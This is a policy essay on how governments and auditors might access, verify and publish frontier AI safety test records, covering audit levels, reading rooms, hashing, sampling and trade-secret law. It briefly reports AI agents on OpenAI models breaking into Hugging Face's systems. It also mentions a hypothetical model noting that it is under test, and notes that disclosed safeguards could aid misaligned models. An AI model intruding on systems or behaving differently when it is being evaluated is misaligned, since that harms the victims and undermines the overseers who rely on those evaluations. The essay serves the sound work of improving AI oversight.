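Developers assured the business committee that they would not release unsafe models. But they use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them, as the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains in its summary of the evidence. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session that would require developers of designated high-risk systems to substantiate their safety claims, give independent evaluators meaningful access, and undergo a new assessment after any material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or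 use.

A new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, could demand independent verification, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. To use these powers, it might collect test records or read them at the company. The separation is useful because engineers may speak more openly to testers who can't fine their employer.

Governments normally have two months to reply to a select committee. The closest to a reply so far came on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that developers should be open about what they know and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

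Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, says the prime minister picked up many of the report's principles. Liam Byrne chairs the business committee, so he has some interest in seeing it that way. The UK already asks companies for openness, and the committee complained that officials can't insist on it.

### Too few readers, old files and false assurance

One problem with filing is that someone has to read the files. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each transcript, the 400 in the invented test would take 100 hours. A model with 50 such tests would take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people. AI search tools would cut this time a lot, but officials would still have to investigate whatever the tools found.

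The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the US testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Supporters of a registry hope that running it would help governments develop the skills they lack. That seems plausible over several years, but it wouldn't help much with the models coming out next month.

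The shortage matters more if the files are meant to stop dangerous releases, because an official has to find the problem in time. After an accident, files that nobody had read could still establish what the company knew, as long as the government had stored them safely.

Files also go out of date. Suppose the invented company registers its model in January and in March lets it work ten times longer on each task. If the next check is in July, the entry could be wrong for four months. To prevent this, the EU code requires an updated Model Report when the company has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code also requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions. The UK committee's plan for a new assessment after material changes has a similar purpose. But the developer will usually be the first to judge whether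 a change is important enough.

People may also mistake filing for approval. Aviation regulators use type certification to approve a design before anyone may use aircraft built to it. A registry entry would involve no such judgement, but if businesses could use only registered models, many customers would probably assume those models were safe. Semafor's columnist doubts that anyone can currently certify an AI model as safe, and thinks the main value of the White House framework is to give the government a head start on what is coming. He also reports safety advocates' objection that secret tests don't inspire confidence. Publishing what officials checked and what they didn't would reduce the risk of false assurance without revealing the file.

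### When several governments want the same file

More than one government may want the test records, or the model itself, and they may disagree about who gets access first. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give the new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them.

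Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that, according to Politico's unnamed sources, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official, also unnamed, told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, because the developers are American companies. Neither company had answered IT Pro's request for confirmation when it published the article.

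Some of the story is better supported. The UK institute said in a September letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the announcement didn't name every model, so it doesn't show whether the institute had received the models in Politico's report. Narayan was confident about future access, but said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

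The dispute was about models, but governments could easily have the same argument about test records. The Seoul commitments specifically name home governments as recipients of sensitive information, and for most of the leading developers that is the US government. Complete records would be of little use to British officials if the US refused to share them.

The EU is in a stronger position because its rules apply to any company that puts a model on its market. An informal White House request wouldn't excuse an American company from those rules. A US national security law might have more effect, since the EU code allows redactions that such laws require.

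Australia may try to avoid collecting every test record itself. On 10 November, its government announced plans for mandatory safety rules, independent evaluation of frontier models and a new regulator. A parliamentary committee has since suggested that companies training models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). One institute could then examine a model and its records, and the others could rely on its findings. This would reduce duplicated work and the number of copies of sensitive files, which would suit countries with few specialists. But the other governments would need to see enough of the evidence to trust the result before the model was released in their countries.

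## The case for outside examiners who read the records but do not keep them

If Australia accepts another country's assessment of a model, it will rely on a conclusion without holding the records behind it. A regulator could do the same with a developer in its own country. An outside examiner would read the test records at the company, tell the regulator what she found, and leave the records there.

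In the invented break-in test, the examiner would read the 400 transcripts, notice the 60 refusals and 40 crashes, and report that the success rate in valid runs was 40% rather than 30%. The regulator would learn that the model had reached the company's own threshold for extra safeguards. It wouldn't receive the prompts and tools that a rival might want to copy, so nobody could steal them from a government server.

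The examiner could also have the refused attempts rerun on site and ask the engineers why they dropped the run that scored 45%, which an official with only a copy of the file could not do.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the general case for this kind of access in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that publication alone can't justify trust in frontier developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also argue that outsiders shouldn't trust companies to check their own work, and that with private auditors, governments wouldn't have to supply all the expertise. Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers under strict terms. Some of the paper's many authors work at groups that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional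 interest in more auditing, but the comparison with other industries seems fair.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can approve a company's safety claims after seeing very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels apply to audits of whole companies, but the invented test roughly illustrates how they differ.

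At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The examiner might run some of her own tests and read the transcripts the company chose to show her. She could say that the 30% figure was consistent with what she saw, but she would have to assume that the company had chosen the transcripts fairly.

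AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements, and has them look at risks across the company. The examiner might read all 400 transcripts and the release memo, then interview the managers who signed it. She could conclude that the figure was wrong and that the managers had relied on it.

At AAL-3, auditors assume even less and examine a wider range of the company's systems and decisions. The examiner might compare the 400 transcripts with records of how the company used its computers to check whether any transcripts were missing. At AAL-4, auditors can rule out any deception large enough to matter. The examiner would have to establish that no one had forged the logs or given her a different model.

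Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An audit today therefore gives a regulator good protection against honest mistakes but much less against a company determined to mislead the auditor.

Because developers keep changing their models, the paper also proposes that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

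### Reading rooms and secure enclaves

A supervised reading room is the simplest way to show someone a file without letting them keep it. Charnock and colleagues list protections that other industries already use, such as screening visitors, escorting them, and banning wireless connections on outside devices. A reading room would work well for a few dozen transcripts but less well for several gigabytes of logs, especially if the company didn't let the examiner bring her own search software.

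If the company forbids notes in a strict room, the examiner may also have no evidence to defend her conclusion when the company disputes it. And if the system logs every file she opens, the company can see which problems she is pursuing before she reports them.

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that can run a program on data while hiding both from the rest of the machine. The examiner could write a program that checks where the model found the hidden string in each successful attempt. The developer would load the transcripts into the enclave, which would release only the type of result both sides had agreed on in advance, such as the number of doubtful successes. The examiner would never see the prompts, and the developer couldn't alter the calculation.

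According to Charnock and colleagues, enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, and privacy-preserving tools in general probably need to become more efficient and less burdensome before companies can use them reliably at scale. A program also finds only the faults its author thought of. Someone reading the transcripts might notice that the model had written about being in a test, which a search for misplaced strings would miss.

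### A fingerprint and a sample of 30

Neither method shows that the file the examiner sees is the one the company had when it approved the launch. To make that checkable, the developer can deposit a digital fingerprint of the file, called a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same string, or to reconstruct a long transcript from it.

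The invented company could hash each transcript separately and give the regulator all 400 strings. A year later, the examiner could hash the transcripts in the reading room and compare the results with the regulator's strings. If they match, the transcripts haven't changed since the company hashed them.

A match doesn't prove that the file was complete or that its contents were true. The examiner needs records from outside the test file to find omissions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power. This could help because the abandoned 45% run would probably have used a lot of it.

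With the hashes in place, the examiner can learn a good deal from a small sample. Suppose, in another version of the example, that the grading program got 20 of the 400 results (5%) wrong. The examiner picks 30 transcripts at random and can recognise a wrong grade. Her chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79% (closer to 80% in practice, because she won't pick the same transcript twice). At 15 minutes each, reading 30 transcripts takes seven and a half hours, compared with 100 hours for the whole file. With only five transcripts, the minimum sample in the EU's code, her chance would be about 23%, and she would need 59 to reach 95%.

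A sample of 30 is better at catching errors that would change the score a lot. For grading mistakes alone to raise the score from 30% to 40%, 40 successes, or 10% of the file, would have to be wrongly marked as failures. The examiner would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. If the program had graded just four results wrongly, she would miss them all about 74% of the time, but four errors couldn't move the score by more than one percentage point.

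These probabilities hold only if the examiner chooses the sample from the whole file. If the company picks the 30 transcripts, or gives her an incomplete set to choose from, the 79% figure no longer applies.

### What the laws require

Illinois was the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The audits start a year later under the engrossed bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The details below also come from that version, which was printed before the signing.

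Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are among the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees as the latest action. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has separate audit rules for "large" and "very large" developers. Large developers have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. For very large developers, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

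California's new law on independent verification organisations sets up a system for approving these auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

| | Illinois act | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with audits from 2028 | Law, with optional audits | Bill | Bill |
| Who picks the auditor | Developer | Developer, if it wants one | Developer | Developer, from licensed verifiers |
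| Who pays | Developer, but not by result | Developer, but not by result | Developer, but not by result | Developer hires the verifier; funding rules to follow |
| What the auditor may see | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | No right of access | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted, plus staff and systems | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted, plus staff and systems |
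| Duty to keep records | Developer keeps the audit report for time in use plus five years | Verifier keeps what it redacts from its own annual report, for five years | Developer keeps the audit report for time in use plus five years | Developer and verifier keep the report and supporting materials for five years |
| What reaches officials | Redacted audit report | Verifier's annual report on its methods and funding | Redacted audit report, and possibly the full one | Full report at least every six months; supporting materials on request |

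The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the act's main safety duties, including the duty to follow its own published framework. She doesn't have to decide whether the framework is good enough. If the invented company's framework allowed a launch at 39%, she could criticise how the 30% score was calculated but would have no duty to question the threshold.

The examiner would probably have a right to see the test transcripts, because developers mustn't make misleading statements about catastrophic risk and she might need the transcripts to check the published figure. But the developer may require her to read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes or copies. It also has no duty to keep the transcripts until she arrives, which could be many months after the test. The state has a right only to the developer's redacted version of her report.

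This is close to purely reading without keeping, and it leaves the regulator with a conclusion it can't easily check. A hash deposit and a duty to keep the transcripts until the audit would fix part of the problem fairly cheaply, but the engrossed bill requires neither.

The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same rules for large developers. Under one clause, officials receive a redacted audit report. Another clause requires developers to send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. The second clause seems to cover the audit report too, but its wording is not entirely clear.

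For very large developers, the bill goes much further. A licensed verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, not just whether it followed its own rules. The company could impose security conditions only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier's report would have to describe any important limits on her access, and it would go to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't edit it first. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to check the findings.

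Under this part of the bill, the verifier would keep the materials supporting her report. Thieves could then steal them from her as well as from the developer, a risk the reading room was meant to avoid. But officials could demand the evidence from someone other than the developer. For the hypothetical test, she might need to keep only the 30 transcripts she sampled and the list of hashes.

In all these versions, the developer chooses and usually pays its examiner. Fathom, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods as the science changes, and that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier whose work fails in practice. But verifiers could also compete by being lenient. The bill bars conflicts of interest, but it would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed.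 Victims could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Losing the licence would therefore be the main penalty for careless work.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They want standard contract terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and experiments with other ways of paying auditors. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies.

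California has begun by setting standards for auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency must publish criteria for approving verifiers by 1 January 2028, covering their expertise, independence and conflicts of interest, and create procedures for suspending them. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An earlier version, summarised in LegiList's *AB 1405*, would have let people report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which would have kept certain reports for ten years after the auditor left the registry. These measures could help a developer or regulator find a competent examiner, but SB 813 does not give that examiner the right to read any transcripts.

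The voluntary White House accord doesn't say how its outside reviews should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

### Who controls what the examiner publishes

The companies and their evaluators are negotiating many of these details privately. Some of the talks concern embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer's premises and systems. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

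Citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, Reuters reported on 13 October that both companies had been asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though one said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October. The companies reportedly feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and preventing an evaluator from being embedded at two developers at once.

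Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

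The replies dispute part of the story but leave the companies with considerable power. A developer with approval rights could block the hypothetical examiner's 40% finding. A right to redact is narrower, but it could have a similar effect if the company classed the abandoned 45% run as confidential. Another person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, so the important question is who decides what counts as confidential.

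Anthropic has named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In September it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators that lists minimum conditions, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

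In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, then went to OpenAI to examine records of what the agents had done. These weren't ordinary pre-deployment test results, but examining them also meant reading a developer's transcripts on the developer's terms.

The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and told the company, which gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Reuters doesn't say whether even that set was complete. If the researchers had stopped after two days, they might have published a confident account based on partial records.

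OpenAI then redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings, and praised the access they eventually received. Readers of the public version have to take their word about the redacted passages.

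The researchers also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. A legal duty to admit examiners would reduce that pressure, because a company couldn't respond to an unwelcome report by keeping everyone out next time. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to admit an auditor every year, but a company that dislikes the report can hire a different auditor the following year.

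## The case for publishing test findings despite trade secrets

Readers of METR and Redwood's public report on OpenAI had to trust the people who had seen the unredacted version. The public must do the same whenever a regulator or auditor reads test records in private. If officials read the invented break-in file and the launch goes ahead, outsiders can't tell whether the officials judged the 60 refusals harmless or never opened the transcripts. Supporters of publication argue that nobody can judge secret oversight, and that people exposed to a risk have a claim to know about it. A hospital deciding how urgently to fix its network would want to know that the model succeeded in 40% of valid attempts, not 30%.

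Publication also lets outsiders check the findings, and they sometimes catch what a regulator missed. *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy* (Spina Alì and Yu, 2021) gives examples from AI and medicine. Independent researchers found that self-driving cars were worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin, and that an algorithm for predicting reoffending discriminated against Black convicts. Independent reviews of drugs that regulators had already approved have led to withdrawals and new labels, in some cases after an honest mistake by the agency and in others after bad faith by the company.

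*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) calls for a network of institutes at universities and non-profits to test models, try to replicate companies' safety claims, and publish their methods and results. The institutes would need money and computers, because companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and hire nearly 70% of new AI PhDs.

Some checks don't require the prompts or break-in methods. Suppose the invented company published a table with one line for each of its 400 attempts, giving the task number and whether the model succeeded, failed, refused or crashed. A student with a spreadsheet could calculate the 40% rate in a few minutes, and could also see whether the model always solved the same 12 tasks or solved every task some of the time. Without the prompts or methods, the table would be of little use to a rival or a criminal.

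### Why almost any test procedure can be a trade secret

The company might still refuse to publish the table, and trade secret law would give it an argument. Julius Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, explains how in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, an essay published on the legal website Lawfare on 15 September 2025. He was writing about bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York that would make developers publish their safety protocols, including details of their tests, but let them redact trade secrets.

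Many kinds of information besides formulas and inventions can be trade secrets. Hattingh's list includes training data, computing power, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a company has achieved a particular capability can qualify. The invented company could therefore try to claim both its abandoned 45% run and its method of combining prompts and tools. Companies in other industries have claimed trade secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and figures on workforce diversity.

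Test procedures are especially easy to claim as trade secrets, because methods and processes are typical examples. Hattingh imagines a developer with an efficient new test that a rival could copy once it learned the basic idea. The developer could black out the whole procedure and still comply with the law. The public would then see a score without knowing what it measured.

Weak trade secret claims can also survive, because often nobody settles whether something is a trade secret until the question reaches a court, and the redaction stands until then. The bills required developers to describe and justify their redactions but didn't define a good justification. Outside California, the bills let attorneys general request the unredacted protocol but didn't specify what those officials could do with it. The Illinois and Michigan bills also required annual audits, but Hattingh doubts that an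 auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to contest a weak claim.

### Hattingh's two remedies and the laws that passed

Hattingh's first remedy is a public-interest exception. Under his draft wording, a developer could not redact information as a trade secret if publishing it was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact that information to protect public safety or national security. The law could also exempt some things from publication entirely, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

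The second is a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who would check them against the legal standard. If the attorney general disagreed with one, the developer could defend it or suggest another way to disclose the information, and would then release an updated version. Officials can already challenge secrecy claims under federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' fracking rules. The chemical rules also let members of the public petition for a challenge.

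California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws, and most of the criticisms still apply. The redaction clauses in California and New York contain neither remedy. New York's law is weaker on this point than the bill Hattingh criticised, because the amended act does not explicitly give officials the right to see the unredacted text. Illinois kept its annual audit, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

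California limits redactions to those "necessary" to protect a trade secret or another listed interest, so the attorney general could presumably sue a company that redacted too much. But he would first have to suspect that it had, and his main clue would be the company's description of what it removed.

Hattingh's remedies would also miss anything the developer left out of the document. California asks for summaries of risk assessments, and a vague summary needs no redactions. The invented company could omit the abandoned run, so the attorney general would have nothing to contest. Hattingh accepts that developers would keep considerable freedom over what they include, but suggests that a law could list categories they must disclose. For the invented test, that list would need to include every setting the engineers tried, with its score.

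### What Monsanto could expect the government to keep secret

Any American law that forces companies to publish trade secrets may conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data that it gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. It sued after Congress allowed the EPA in 1978 to disclose most such data to qualified people who asked for it, even if that revealed trade secrets.

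The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether disclosure would take that property depended mainly on whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, meaning a justified belief on which it had invested money. The answer differed across three periods.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law said | Protected expectation of secrecy |
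|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about disclosing safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA could not disclose data that it and the company considered trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could disclose most safety data | No |

In the first period, the law was silent on disclosure, which didn't amount to a promise of confidentiality. Pesticides had long been a matter of public concern and regulation, so Monsanto should have realised that the government might one day disclose the data. Justice O'Connor disagreed and thought that publishing the pre-1972 data would also be a taking. In the third period, Monsanto knew the terms and submitted its data anyway, in exchange for the right to sell registered pesticides. It had an explicit guarantee of confidentiality only in the middle period.

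Even for that period, the Court held that the lower court was wrong to block the EPA, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards. Hattingh incorrectly writes that the Court struck down part of the law.

A legislature that promises secrecy now can therefore repeal the promise later, but it may have to compensate developers. Suppose a state collects the invented file in 2027 under a promise of confidentiality and repeals the promise in 2029. If it then published the 2027 file, it might owe the company the value of the trade secrets in it. It could publish files submitted after the repeal with little risk of a successful claim, provided that developers submitted them voluntarily in return for some benefit. California may already have made such a promise by exempting developers' internal-use summaries from its public records law.

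### Tobacco recipes and drug prices

A company may have a protected expectation of secrecy even if nobody promised it. In *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit ruled for tobacco companies that had sued over a Massachusetts disclosure law before handing anything over. The law required them to report the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, and it allowed the state to publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health".

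Judge Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, found that legal tradition supported the companies' expectation of secrecy. Massachusetts had protected trade secrets since at least 1868, and neither the federal government nor other states published complete ingredient lists for individual brands. He then weighed the companies' loss against the public benefit. Some of the brands were worth billions of dollars, and he thought a state should have to show more than a possible benefit before destroying the secrets behind them.

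Torruella was more sympathetic to narrower laws. Minnesota published only whether a product contained certain substances, such as arsenic and lead. Texas collected full ingredient lists but did not publish trade secrets. The companies had complied with both laws without complaint. He also suspected that a complete list might bury the dangerous ingredients among harmless ones. Something similar could happen if a developer published 400 raw transcripts without explaining that 100 attempts were invalid.

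Massachusetts argued that the companies could avoid disclosure by not selling there. Torruella replied that permission to sell a legal product was not a government benefit comparable to Monsanto's registration. His reasoning could be a problem for an AI law that simply made publication a condition of releasing a model. Hattingh suggests offering something in return, such as registration or protection from some lawsuits.

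No majority agreed on the reasoning, so the decision is a less certain guide than its result suggests. Judge Selya supported only the outcome. He thought that once a company reasonably expects secrecy, the government must pay for disclosing the secret, however good its reasons. Under Torruella's approach, a strong safety reason might justify publication without payment. Hattingh's wording would do better than the Massachusetts law under that test, because it requires publication to be necessary to inform the public, not just potentially useful.

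A newer case adds support for his public-interest exception. An Oregon law requires drug companies to report pricing information and lets the state publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it. A lower court had found that the law took the companies' property, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Reverses PhRMA Win Against Oregon's Drug Law* (2025). In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), Judge Bea dissented on free speech but agreed with the majority on the property claim. He reasoned that Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception, so companies could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy.

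Oregon had never used the exception, according to a court summary that PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's lobbying group, attached to a Supreme Court petition. The judges were therefore ruling on the law as written, and a company whose secrets the state had published might have a stronger case. PhRMA objects that, under the court's reasoning, drug makers could never bring such a claim.

The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal courts in California, so a public-interest exception in SB 53 would probably have a good chance of being upheld there. Hattingh argues that nobody yet knows what secrecy AI companies can reasonably expect, and that laws protecting every trade secret now will help create the expectation that later blocks disclosure.

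### How Europe releases reports on medicines

A public-interest exception determines whether information can be released, but a regulator also has to decide who gets it, when and on what terms. Spina Alì and Yu think European medicines regulation offers a model. Drug companies submit clinical trial reports to the European Medicines Agency, which uses them to judge whether a drug is safe and effective. By some estimates, the trials for a drug cost over $1 billion. A rival with access to these reports could present the results as its own in another country and get its version approved there first.

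Under the agency's 2019 policy, as Spina Alì and Yu describe it, anyone who creates a username and password can read the reports on screen. Users who prove their identity can also download them, and research organisations must register this way if they want to use the data for academic work. Readers promise to use the reports only for non-commercial purposes and not to seek approval for a drug outside the EU.

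The agency doesn't treat trial results as confidential by default. A company that wants to withhold commercially confidential information has to object to the release of the specific passages that contain it. The policy defines this as information that isn't public and could harm the company's commercial interests if released. Relevant factors include how new the drug is, how competitive its market is and whether other countries have approved it. Under EU law, the data in clinical reports should generally no longer count as confidential once the agency has approved the drug or the company has withdrawn its application.

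Regulators can also release only part of the test data. A drug regulator, for example, could publish safety data but withhold data on how the body absorbs and responds to the drug. Researchers could then look for side effects, while a rival would lack evidence it needs for approval in most other countries.

In 2021, Spina Alì and Yu criticised a draft of the EU's AI Act for keeping companies' documents confidential by default and giving access only to public authorities. They proposed letting outside reviewers run simulations on random samples of a company's data. A regulator could delay release by about a year, require a deposit that readers would lose if they leaked anything, and refuse readers who couldn't offer adequate guarantees.

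For the invented test, a registered researcher might get the outcome table at launch and redacted transcripts a year later. To withhold its method of combining prompts, the company would have to identify the passages that describe it and object to their release. This arrangement would work only if a public body had the records or could obtain them, so it would suit the EU better than California, which receives few test results. The threat of losing a deposit also wouldn't deter a ransomware gang that could learn of an unpatched flaw in hospital software.

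### Attackers and mistakes that nobody can undo

The best reason not to publish everything is that attackers could use it. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues warn that details of safeguards could help both attackers and misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. They also worry about races between companies. If a developer revealed that it had shifted much of its computing power to internal AI research, rivals might feel pressure to speed up their own.

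One recommendation is to publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or to outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements. Its proponents concede that a company could still suffer reputational damage if its practices turn out to be worrying. Supporters of publication see that risk as one reason to publish.

Summaries bring back the original difficulty, because someone has to decide what goes in them. A summary that gives only the 30% score is safe but nearly useless for checking the test, while the table of 400 outcomes is almost as safe and much more useful. A law could therefore require the table, the test plan with its 40% threshold, and a list of every setting tried. It could also keep working break-in methods out of public versions until someone fixes the flaws, or permanently if nobody can.

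Publication is also irreversible. A regulator that wrongly withholds the 45% run can publish it next year, but it can't recall a published method from everyone who has copied it. This favours releasing the safest material first and adding more later. But delay can also do harm, because a full report published a year later won't help the patients of a hospital that someone has already used the model to attack. For a finding that people could act on immediately, such as a failure of the model's safeguards, the public could get a short warning at once and the technical details after the repair.

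### Would developers write less down?

Publication might also make developers more careful about what they record. An engineer who expects strangers to read her notes may raise her worries about the 45% run by phone instead of in a memo. Managers may avoid setting a threshold in advance or commissioning a test that could produce an alarming score. The public, regulators and the company's own safety staff would then get cleaner files with less information in them.

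The evidence on this comes from other industries and is indirect. The Supreme Court noted that Monsanto continued to expand its research and submit data after the 1978 law allowed disclosure, which suggests that publication doesn't necessarily stop companies from testing. But Monsanto needed the data to register its pesticides, and most American AI developers face no comparable requirement. By contrast, the First Circuit's lead opinion mentions that some tobacco companies apparently withdrew products from markets with disclosure rules, or changed the recipes to avoid disclosing certain ingredients. An AI developer might similarly delay a release in a state with strict publication rules. Neither example shows whether employees became less frank in writing.

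Publishing test findings may also improve the records themselves. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can check a company's later claims against its earlier disclosures, and cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. In the invented case, engineers who knew that outsiders would recalculate the score might look for refusals and crashes before publishing it.

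The effect of publication on record-keeping probably depends on which records become public. Testing software can save transcripts and scores automatically, so publishing a table based on them shouldn't tempt many engineers to stop keeping logs. Publishing emails and the release memo is more likely to make people less frank, because they choose what to write in them. A law could require developers to keep a log of every run and publish the results, but show the memo only to a regulator or auditor. An engineer could then write down her doubts about an abandoned run without expecting them to be published.

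## Whether records given to a government stay confidential

An engineer who writes down her doubts only for a regulator needs the regulator to keep them private, and her employer needs it to protect the company's prompts and tools. It matters a great deal whether officials keep a copy of the file or only read it. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a federal agency can refuse a request for its records only if one of nine exemptions applies.

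In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that FOIA didn't cover data on diabetes treatments that federally funded private researchers had collected and kept. The government had a right to obtain the data but had never used that right. By the same reasoning, a regulator's power to inspect a developer's transcripts wouldn't open them to FOIA requests. If an official took copies of 30 transcripts back to her agency, those copies would probably become agency records, and so would her report on them.

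### A request for the break-in file

Suppose a company files the full record of its break-in test with a federal agency, marks it confidential, and gets a written promise that officials won't publish it. After the AI system launches, a journalist requests the file. The agency normally has 20 working days to decide, although large requests often take much longer.

Under an executive order that President Reagan signed in 1987, an agency must first notify a company before releasing information the company has marked as confidential, and give it time to object. The company would then explain which parts of its test records it wants to protect and why.

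A US agency that wanted to withhold safety test records requested under the Freedom of Information Act would rely mainly on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. For 45 years, courts generally decided whether commercial or financial information was confidential by asking whether its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamp payments every year. The Court held, by six votes to three, that such information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance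 is necessary.

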